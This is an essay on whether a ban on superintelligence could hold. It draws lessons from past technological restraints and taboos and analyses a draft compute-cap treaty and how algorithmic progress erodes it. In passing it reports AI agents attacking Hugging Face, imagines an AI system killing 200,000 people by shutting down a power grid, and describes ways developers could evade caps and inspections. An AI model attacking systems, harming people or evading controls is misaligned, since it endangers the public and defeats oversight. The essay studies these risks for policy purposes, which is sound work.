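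### Supersonic airliners and nuclear digging

In 1964 the American government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see how people would react to the sonic booms. About a quarter of residents said they could not live with the booms. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land. Concorde, built by Britain and France, still crossed the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound until 2003. But it burned so much fuel that only the two countries' national airlines bought it, so supersonic travel might have remained a luxury even without the ban.

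The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land lasted 52 years before President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in June 2025. By then, an American company had reported flying a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. A ban is hard to defend if engineers can fix the problem that justified it.

Governments also gave up using nuclear explosions for engineering. The United States carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973, hoping to dig harbours and release natural gas from rock. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 such explosions, some to put out burning gas wells. But the American gas came out radioactive, and ordinary explosives and drilling could do most of these jobs. A device for digging a harbour is also hard to tell from a bomb, which is why the 1996 treaty against nuclear tests makes no exception for peaceful ones. Nobody is known to have set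 off a peaceful nuclear explosion since 1988.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops spread across the European Union in the 1990s, as people lost confidence in food regulators. Cattle with mad cow disease had infected humans, and Belgian farmers had given their chickens feed contaminated with dioxin. Neither scandal involved GM crops. In 1999 several governments said they would block new approvals, and the EU approved none until 2004. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization.

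Since 2015 European governments have been free to ban GM crops that the EU has approved, and more than half of them soon did. Spanish farmers still grow a GM maize, and farmers across Europe feed their animals imported GM soya. Europeans therefore give up much less by refusing to grow the crops, because they still get many of the benefits from crops grown in Brazil. The restraint may also be narrowing, since negotiators provisionally agreed in December 2025 to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the GM rules.

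### Cooling the planet

Aircraft could cool the Earth by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere, where they would reflect sunlight. In *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023), Heninger estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A single large country would gain far less, perhaps $10 billion a year, but that might still justify acting alone.

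Until 2006 scientists treated even writing about geoengineering as taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric scientist, published on it, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Researchers also tried to run two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed such work, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against these experiments. Korzekwa notes that this restraint sustains itself, because opponents object that nobody has shown the experiments to be safe, and blocking them leaves researchers with little evidence of safety.

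Heninger thinks the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than the risks of letting the planet warm. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming*, take seriously the possibility that geoengineering is worse than climate change. If it could be, governments may be holding back out of ordinary caution, and their restraint is weaker evidence about whether they can resist a technology they expect to benefit them.

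In 2022 a small American startup released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico without asking the government, which then said it would ban such experiments. In 2025 a British research agency announced funding for several small outdoor trials of geoengineering. By then, people increasingly presented it as an emergency remedy, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025).

### What helps a restraint last

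| Technology | Gain from breaking the restraint | Who could break it | Could they hide it? | Substitutes | Years held | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New guns in Japan | Small in peacetime, large in war | Regional lords | Yes, for a long time | Old guns, swords, bows | About 250 | Ended after foreign warships arrived |
| Supersonic flight over American land | Faster trips, doubtful profits | A few aircraft makers | No | Ordinary airliners | 52 | President ordered repeal in 2025 |
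| New reactors in the United States | Up to $16 billion a year, plus cleaner air | Power companies | No | Coal, gas, wind, solar | 35, from 1978 to 2013 | Two reactors built, interest growing |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Over €50 billion by 2008, by a pro-nuclear government's estimate | The state and power companies | No | Gas, imported electricity | 39 so far | In force, but the government wants to end it |
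| GM crops in the EU | Moderate, mostly for farmers and seed companies | Seed companies, millions of farmers | Not easily, because tests detect altered genes | Ordinary crops, imported GM feed | 27 so far, with exceptions | Partly in force |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Small | States with nuclear weapons | Only very small ones | Ordinary explosives, drilling | 38 so far | In force |
| Outdoor geoengineering experiments | Perhaps $10 billion a year for a large country, if they led to use | Many states, some companies | Small ones | Cutting emissions, sea walls | About 12, from 2010 to 2022 | Small private releases, public funding |

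Most of the restraints that lasted more than thirty years applied to technologies with good substitutes and were hard to break in secret. In most cases, no single company or government stood to gain much by breaking them. Geoengineering experiments had the weakest substitutes, and a startup with a few balloons could ignore the opposition. It is hard to tell which features matter most, because there are only seven cases and the helpful features tend to occur together.

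Restraint can also get easier to maintain over time. Manufacturers usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. Korzekwa writes that nuclear plants were getting cheaper in this way until about 1970, when their cost began to rise. With fewer new plants to build, the industry had fewer chances to learn, and the resulting high costs gave power companies another reason not to build.

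### How well the cases fit AI

AI lacks several of these features. A superintelligence would be useful for almost any kind of work, so it would be much harder to replace than a supersonic airliner. The best substitute might be the AI that people already have. If the models of 2026 could meet most of the demand, as old matchlocks did for Japanese farmers, people might more easily tolerate a ceiling on AI capabilities.

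Private companies can also profit directly from AI. Korzekwa expects them to capture value from AI more easily than from nuclear power or geoengineering. Maas notes that governments and companies have found it easier to abandon technologies that needed many years of uncertain work before they made any money. AI developers, by contrast, can sell a product at each step towards superintelligence.

Heninger expects human-level AI to be expensive enough to limit how many groups can build it, but not so expensive that only the largest countries can. Falling computer prices would let more groups try. Copying also makes the spread of AI harder to control. A country that acquires the plans for a reactor still has to spend years building it, but a thief who steals a model's weights has the finished product. Cheating may also be harder to spot. An unfinished nuclear plant is obvious, but Korzekwa points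 out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

He is most hopeful about social norms. An oil executive who paid to cool the planet to protect his business would sound to him like a Bond villain, and he thinks the world would be much safer if people saw building AI in defiance of regulations the same way. But the norm against geoengineering formed when the field was small and new, whereas a great many researchers have already built their careers on AI.

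The biggest difference is that restraint on AI could fail with far less cheating than restraint on nuclear power. People who worry about nuclear waste probably think two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so every plant left unbuilt helps. But a single superintelligence could endanger everyone. Korzekwa concludes that even if AI regulation worked as well as nuclear regulation has, it might not be enough.

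By that standard, most of the historical restraints failed even while they were in force, because others kept making or using the technology. France ran dozens of reactors next to Italy, Spain grew GM maize and Sendai made guns. Only peaceful nuclear explosions appear to have stopped everywhere, and governments had little to gain from them. No case here shows the whole world giving up a technology that many people badly wanted and could have built.

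### When people called other technologies inevitable

Maas points out that some technologies that many people once thought inevitable were never built, in reply to the argument that none of this matters because superintelligence is inevitable. In the 1960s Boeing was so sure supersonic airliners would take over long-distance travel that it designed the 747 to be easy to convert into a freighter. The American Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had about 100. In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable*, a technology ethicist makes a related argument against treating AI's sceptics as if they were as hopeless as the weavers who resisted mechanical looms.

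These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who says that a technology is certain to arrive. They are weaker evidence that people can stop AI, because restraint was only part of why the predictions failed. Concorde also lost money, and Americans needed less new electricity than planners had expected. The weavers failed to stop the loom, which made its owners rich, and in that respect AI looks more like the loom than like Concorde.

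## How are scientific taboos made, and why do some wear away?

A ban on superintelligence would be much easier to enforce if hardly anyone wanted to break it. A law alone doesn't create that attitude, but a taboo can. Governments have come to treat two kinds of weapon as taboo, and biologists have tried to rule out several kinds of experiment. Some of the biologists' rules lasted only a few years, and others are still in force after decades.

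### How a taboo differs from a calculated ban

A government that imposes a calculated ban has estimated that something would do more harm than good. If the benefits grow or the danger shrinks, it has a reason to lift the ban. People who hold a taboo don't make that estimate. Most people would refuse to eat a dead relative even if a doctor assured them the meat was safe, and they would think badly of anyone who even weighed the benefits.

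In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Nina Tannenwald (2005) asks why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. She defines a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition on behaviour that people see as dangerous. The nuclear taboo sets a clear limit, so everyone would know if a government crossed it, and people expect that the consequences would be terrible. Over time, leaders came to take the prohibition for granted.

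Nuclear weapons had no such stigma at first. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1956 America's most senior military officer predicted that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them.

Tannenwald traces the change partly to campaigners. A petition to ban the bomb drew 500 million signatures in 1950. The Soviet Union encouraged the petition because it wanted to discredit a weapon in which America was ahead. Individual leaders also mattered. President Truman halted the atomic bombing after he saw reports of its effects, and he later kept the bombs in civilian hands. Each year without a nuclear attack then made another attack harder to justify.

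Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear of retaliation does not fully explain why governments held back. They point out that the United States had almost all the world's nuclear weapons for about ten years and still did not use them in Korea or in several other crises. It also did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels during the Second World War, although gas would have been very effective and Japan posed no threat of retaliating in kind. Price and Tannenwald accept that deterrence, luck and a shortage of bombs also played a part.

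The taboo on poison gas began almost by accident. In 1899 an international conference in The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had developed one. Delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't think it would matter. Germany then used gas in the First World War. In the 1920s the chemical industry exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs, which frightened the public into wanting a ban. Diplomats could then present the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as restating an old rule.

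Avoiding gas became one way governments showed that they were civilised, so the taboo gave less protection to people Europeans considered uncivilised. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s but denied it until the last year of the war.

A violation can even strengthen a taboo if the culprit is ashamed to admit it. After the 2013 gas attack in Syria, *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price 2013) argued that the taboo on chemical weapons was growing stronger because both sides denied responsibility and most governments condemned the attack. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price describes the taboo as a dotted line that hardened over a century into a solid red one.

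The nuclear taboo covers only the use of nuclear weapons, and nine countries still own them. A taboo on superintelligence would also have to cover building it.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another. Some worried that a bacterium with a gene from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

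The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the risk. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976. It began to relax them in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

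By then there was evidence that the work was safer than people had feared. Researchers had put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and given the bacteria to mice, which hardly ever caught the virus. The technique had also become valuable. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded Genentech in 1976. Two years later its scientists used bacteria to make human insulin, which American regulators approved for diabetics in 1982.

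The scientists at Asilomar never wanted a lasting ban, so they would not have seen the later relaxation of the rules as a failure. They wanted time to find out how dangerous the experiments were, and they could do that with weakened bacteria in a sealed laboratory. Researchers might not be able to test superintelligence in the same way, because a system too weak to escape may reveal little about how a stronger one would behave.

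### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Politicians soon tried to stop anyone from cloning a person. President Clinton barred federal funding for it within weeks, European states began signing a treaty against it in 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. In 2005 the UN General Assembly called on states to prohibit human cloning in a non-binding declaration. The US Congress has never passed a ban, partly because members could not agree whether to forbid cloning embryos for research too.

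Nobody has produced a verified human clone. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company with ties to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl. It never let independent scientists test her DNA.

Cloning a person has become more feasible since then. In 2013 scientists in Oregon extracted stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2018 a team in Shanghai announced the birth of two cloned monkeys, after transferring 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. A similar attempt with humans would put many women through failed pregnancies, so ordinary caution explains some of the restraint. But people also find the idea repellent. Gallup has asked Americans about it regularly since 2001, and in every poll fewer than a fifth have called cloning humans morally acceptable, while far more accept cloning animals.

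### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to disable a gene that helps the virus enter cells. The girls could pass the changes, including any mistakes, on to their own children. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

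In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies, to give countries time to decide whether to ever allow it. In May 2025, three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium.

By then, companies were entering the field. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* recounts reports from 2025 that three startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering editing embryos for use in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. According to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy* (2026), Origin's scientists test gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, and their work is still at a very early stage.

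Tie argues that if editing proves safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it for families with diseases such as Huntington's. One couple who donated embryos want to spare their children a condition that the mother has, and it is hard to feel disgust at that wish when she lost most of her large intestine to the condition at 13. Many such couples can already screen their embryos for one without the harmful mutation, which weakens the medical case for editing. But this couple found only one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage.

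Since 2015 Congress has barred American regulators from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Tie hopes to persuade it to lift the ban. R. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, fears "genome-editing tourism", in which patients travel to clinics in countries with looser rules. Most scientists still think it is too early to make edited babies, NPR reports, and some suspect that the companies really want to enhance babies. But the stigma has faded since 2018. He Jiankui kept his experiment secret until the twins were born, whereas Tie gives journalists tours of her laboratory, although she asked NPR not to reveal the address.

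### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems might fail to respond to it, because they recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it.

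In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the 38 signatories had doubted the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror life themselves. They concluded that nobody should create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerged that it was safe, and that funders should not support such work. They asked for no new limits on research into mirror molecules, which might be used in long-lasting drugs. Mirror bacteria could help manufacture these drugs, but so could other methods.

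Other institutions took up the warning. In June 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris brought together nearly a hundred experts to discuss it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose co-chairs include a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration and the president of a Chinese research institute, set out to recommend policies. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reported in July that no research group was known to be trying to create mirror organisms.

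Scientists still disagree about where to stop. Every cell needs ribosomes, the structures that assemble its proteins. Some researchers want to build a mirror ribosome because it could make useful molecules more easily, but others think this would bring scientists too close to creating mirror life. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that regulators should not "draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because even a small violation would then put the world at risk. The biochemist David Perrin doubts that the danger is so great. He thinks the evidence that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems is weak, and that several common antibiotics would still work against them.

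Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the halt to five conditions. The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no companies had invested in mirror life, no government had staked its competitive position on creating it first, the research community was small, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. Adamala herself had been one of four lead researchers on a major American grant for mirror cells.

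Mint suggests that the halt needed all five conditions, but one case can't establish that. It is also too early to call the halt a success, because nobody has yet had the chance to defy the warning. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), which the think tank RAND published in November, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

### The 14-day limit

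Embryo researchers also kept a rule for decades while nobody could break it. In 1979 an American ethics board proposed that scientists not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Britain wrote the limit into law in 1990. At about that age, an embryo develops a groove called the primitive streak and can no longer split into twins, so some people regard it as the point when an individual begins to exist. But scientists could not keep embryos alive in a dish for much more than a week.

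Scientists kept the 14-day limit on growing human embryos for 37 years while it didn't restrict their research, but the profession began to abandon it within five years of its first doing so. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and ended the experiments to respect the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the limit from its list of forbidden practices and recommended that reviewers judge longer experiments case by case. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending the legal limit to 28 days, which would require a new law.

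### Why cloning stayed taboo and gene splicing did not

Gene splicing, cloning and mirror life all began with a fairly small group of experts, many of whom relied on public money. Agencies could withhold their grants, and journals could refuse their papers. This helps explain why scientists could agree on a pause so quickly. It doesn't explain why some pauses lasted, because gene splicers were also a small community and they resumed most of their work within a year.

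Profit and disgust seem to matter more. Gene splicing could provide insulin for millions of diabetics, and few people were revolted by altered bacteria. Human cloning offered couples almost nothing they could not get from ordinary fertility treatment. The line was also clear, since a DNA test can show whether a baby is a clone. With so few cases, nobody can say how long disgust would have prevented human cloning if it had been profitable.

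Medical benefit wears a taboo down because it gives people a decent reason to break it. Competition between countries adds to the pressure, since a scientist who can't do the work in one country may be able to do it in another. Substitutes can either protect a taboo or weaken it. Fertility treatment reduced the pressure to clone people, but scientists have also learned to build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which let them do some of the research that the 14-day limit would otherwise prevent. An AI company could similarly obey a limit on each model while linking thousands of permitted models into a much more capable system.

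### Would superintelligence attract the same stigma?

A mushroom cloud is unmistakable, but people might not recognise a superintelligence, because developers would probably reach it through a series of slightly better models. The sponsors of the American ban changed their own definition within three weeks. Oehm's advice implies drawing the line well short of superintelligence, perhaps at a certain amount of training compute. Companies might obey such a limit, but a threshold of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations seems unlikely to provoke disgust. A rule against AI that designs its own successors would be easier to picture, although developers already use AI for much of that work.

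The line between nuclear and conventional weapons was also man-made, Tannenwald writes, and people had to defend it as engineers built smaller nuclear bombs. A first step in stigmatising something is to place it in a separate category, as the UN did in 1948 when it defined "weapons of mass destruction". President Trump's plan to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents would instead put superintelligence in the same category as ordinary AI. If the term also covers a program that helps a clerk write emails, campaigners will find it harder to stigmatise superintelligence.

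AI researchers are much harder to organise than the few people who worked on mirror life. Many work for rival companies that pay for their own research and need not publish it, so neither grant agencies nor journals could stop them. They also disagree about the danger. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is far from the broad agreement that Mint credits with stopping work on mirror life.

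Public opinion is more favourable. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in early 2025, 60 percent of British adults supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. Both organisations campaign against superintelligence, which may have affected how they worded the questions. The polls came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, so opinion may have changed.

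Support for a ban is not yet a taboo. People who would accept superintelligence once it is proven safe are still weighing its dangers, and they might change their minds if it seemed likely to cure a disease they had. Even the nuclear taboo may be weaker than it looks. In a 2017 study by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the evidence from such research impressive but contested, and criticises scholars for treating every decision not to use nuclear weapons as either rational calculation or obedience to a norm.

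American surveys up to 2025 gave little sign that everyday use of AI was making people less afraid of it. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in 2025, while the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely moved, from 52 to 50 percent. People can also accept one use of a technology and abhor another. The French get most of their electricity from nuclear reactors, and this has not made nuclear war acceptable to them. Dependence may be a bigger threat to a taboo than familiarity. An accountant whose firm needs next year's model to keep up with its rivals has a practical reason to oppose a ceiling on AI capabilities, even if she is uneasy about superintelligence.

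### Could a disaster create a taboo?

Suppose that in 2031 an AI system shuts down a country's power grid for weeks and 200,000 people die. The public would see pictures of dark hospitals and hear from survivors. Campaigners who had spent years asking for a ban would have a large audience, and some researchers would leave the field out of shame. Politicians might compete to condemn superintelligence, much as the Soviet Union condemned the bomb while building its own. Each year without superintelligence would make building it seem stranger, until a new generation took the prohibition for granted.

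But Hiroshima did not have this effect at first. Most Americans thought the bombing had helped win the war, and according to Tannenwald, governments began to absorb the taboo in the years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had built thousands of warheads. If a taboo on superintelligence also took nearly twenty years to form, somebody could build a superintelligence first.

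People might also blame the operator instead of the technology. Tannenwald describes a traditional military argument that weapons are morally neutral and only their use can be wrong. An AI company could likewise blame a careless customer, and a frightened government might decide it needs stronger AI to stop the next attack. A disaster terrible enough to overcome these arguments might leave no survivors to uphold the taboo.

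A law passed before a disaster could help a taboo form faster afterward. Germany broke the 1899 ban on gas shells within sixteen years, but Price and Tannenwald think diplomats would probably not have agreed on the bans of the 1920s without the earlier one. Likewise, even if legislators passed a ban on superintelligence as a gesture and companies found ways around it, it might give people a rule to return to once they had a reason to take it seriously.

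## What would have to be controlled, and would control get harder over time?

Inspectors cannot measure superintelligence, so a lasting ban would have to limit things they can observe, such as computer chips, training runs and researchers' work. One of the most detailed designs is a fifteen-article draft treaty that the Technical Governance Team at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025.

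Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and the treaty would count any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build one. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they call its numbers guesses and warn that new ways of developing AI could weaken it.

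### Limits on training

The draft's main limits are on training compute. Anybody could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques from an official list. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, unless the treaty's technical body made an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving cars.

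The upper limit is far below the compute that leading companies already use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they wanted a margin for better methods. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels, since it required navies to scrap dozens of warships.

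By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them, which no treaty could recall. For models that predate it, the draft treaty instead limits post-training, the further training of a finished model, to 10²³ FLOP. Under that limit, by the usual rule of thumb, a developer could train a model with one trillion weights on about 17 billion more fragments of text. That might be enough to keep the model up to date with the news, but it is less than a thousandth of the 20 trillion fragments it might have been trained on originally.

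### What people could still use

Services such as ChatGPT could keep running in supervised data centres, at roughly the level of capability they had when the treaty began. Scientists could build specialised systems for diagnosing diseases, discovering drugs or modelling the climate, as long as the work did not make AI more capable in general. Hobbyists could train small models at home. A hospital in 2055 might have excellent new software for reading scans but still use a general-purpose assistant from the late 2020s.

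Officials would find it hard to decide what counts as specialised. A drug company would want a model that reads papers, plans experiments and writes code, and those skills are also useful for designing AI. Granting exceptions generously could let general capabilities through, while being strict would block some of the medical research the treaty is meant to protect.

### Finding and watching the chips

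A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one that a well-funded university laboratory might have. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the lower training limit, 10²² FLOP, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit, 10²⁴ FLOP.

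Governments would start with the biggest clusters, aiming to monitor those with more than 10,000 H100 chips on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by the tenth day and those with more than 100 by the hundredth. The rest could take two years. An H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so satellites can spot a large data centre from its power lines and waste heat. Finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult, and the authorities would depend on sales records, informers and sting operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

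New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. The treaty's governing council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, to slow any breakout (a party's rush from compliance to the forbidden capability). But China is developing its own supply chain, so production may become less concentrated.

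Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore install slow cables that allow finished models to run but make large-scale training impractical. They could also measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If they still could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Engineers might build chips that report their own use securely, but Scher and colleagues expect this to take another two to five years.

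### The council, the exits and the outsiders

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and both would have to agree to every decision. The council could admit other countries later. A technical body would handle daily work under a director-general, who could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. The treaty would have no end date. Members would review it every three years, but only the council could amend it.

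These vetoes would stop one government from relaxing the cap on its own, but they would also make the cap hard to tighten. If China wanted to lower it in 2040 and the United States refused, the cap would not change. The council would also have to agree unanimously to each surprise inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies to reduce this problem, and it offers asylum to whistleblowers.

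A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. They could do the same to countries that never joined, starting with sanctions and using sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues think outsiders matter because a Chinese company might catch up only six months into an American pause. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably reach their level in a couple of years.

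The same researchers doubt that these rules would always work. North Korea left the main nuclear treaty, and sanctions did not stop it from building bombs. A stronger version of the draft could let the United States and China install kill switches in each other's data centres. Even then, leaders who suspected a secret project might consider abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence first. In mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign anything like this. The researchers suggest starting with smaller steps, including a hotline like the one the White House began to set up with China in September 2026.

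### Why a fixed cap decays

A fixed cap on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, which is 500 times the MIRI cap. If better methods multiply the efficiency of training by g each year, a model trained at the cap will match Grok 4 after ln 500 / ln g years.

If training efficiency triples every year, a legal training run could match Grok 4 in about 5.7 years. It would take 3.5 years if efficiency grows sixfold a year, and 34 years if it grows 1.2-fold. These figures extrapolate from past trends, and progress could speed up or stop. Grok 4 was not a superintelligence, so matching it would not in itself defeat the ban, but the limit would keep weakening. After ten years of tripling, a legal training run would be equivalent to more than a hundred Grok 4 training runs.

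The council could keep lowering the cap, as Yudkowsky proposed, but it would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year to offset a yearly tripling in the efficiency of training methods. After ten years the cap would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 can do in roughly five hours. After thirty years it would be about 5 × 10⁹, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. Methods probably can't improve that much, because no useful model could be trained with so little computation. But a falling cap would become unenforceable long before then. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible.

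### How quickly methods improve

The estimate of a threefold yearly gain comes from a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a higher figure. They used scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, C. They assumed that C = k log F + b, where F is the training compute, k is how much extra compute raises capability, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

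This estimate is very uncertain. It uses only three families of Meta's models, and they gave such different values of k that the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues also assume that better methods help small and large training runs equally.

Their results also suggest that a cap on compute, without limits on research, would probably slow AI progress rather than durably restrain it. The most capable models were improving by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If developers had stopped increasing compute, better methods could still have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, progress would have slowed by a little less than half.

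Post-training may speed up the decay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training adds a threefold gain each year. If that multiplies with the threefold gain in initial training, the combined gain is ninefold a year, and a model at the cap would match Grok 4 in less than three years.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the best reason to think that a cap would weaken more slowly. They removed the past decade's major inventions from small language models to measure how much each had helped. Together, the inventions had made small models only 7.9 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of about 1.2 a year. Adding rough published estimates for three improvements they could not test brings the total to about 76 times, or a factor of 1.5 a year.

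Larger models gained much more. Most of the difference came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of typical notable models in 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. Some apparent progress in methods therefore came from using more compute. If future inventions also bring large gains only in large training runs, a cap on compute would slow the progress in methods that weakens the cap over time. Researchers might not notice a good invention if they could test it only on small models.

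But the cap in the MIRI draft is about 80 times higher than the 2023 scale that Gundlach and colleagues considered, so developers could still get large gains from inventions that need scale. The list of approved techniques would do more than the cap to prevent this, because nobody could legally test a new method above 10²² FLOP. The experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million weights, and they leave out everything developed since 2023, including models that reason at length before answering. Relying on the 34-year figure would therefore be risky.

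| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Years until a 10²⁴ FLOP model matches Grok 4 | Years until a 10²² FLOP model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 34 | 59 |
| 1.5 times | The same, plus published estimates for untested improvements | 15 | 27 |
| 2.1 times | The same researchers, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 8.4 | 15 |
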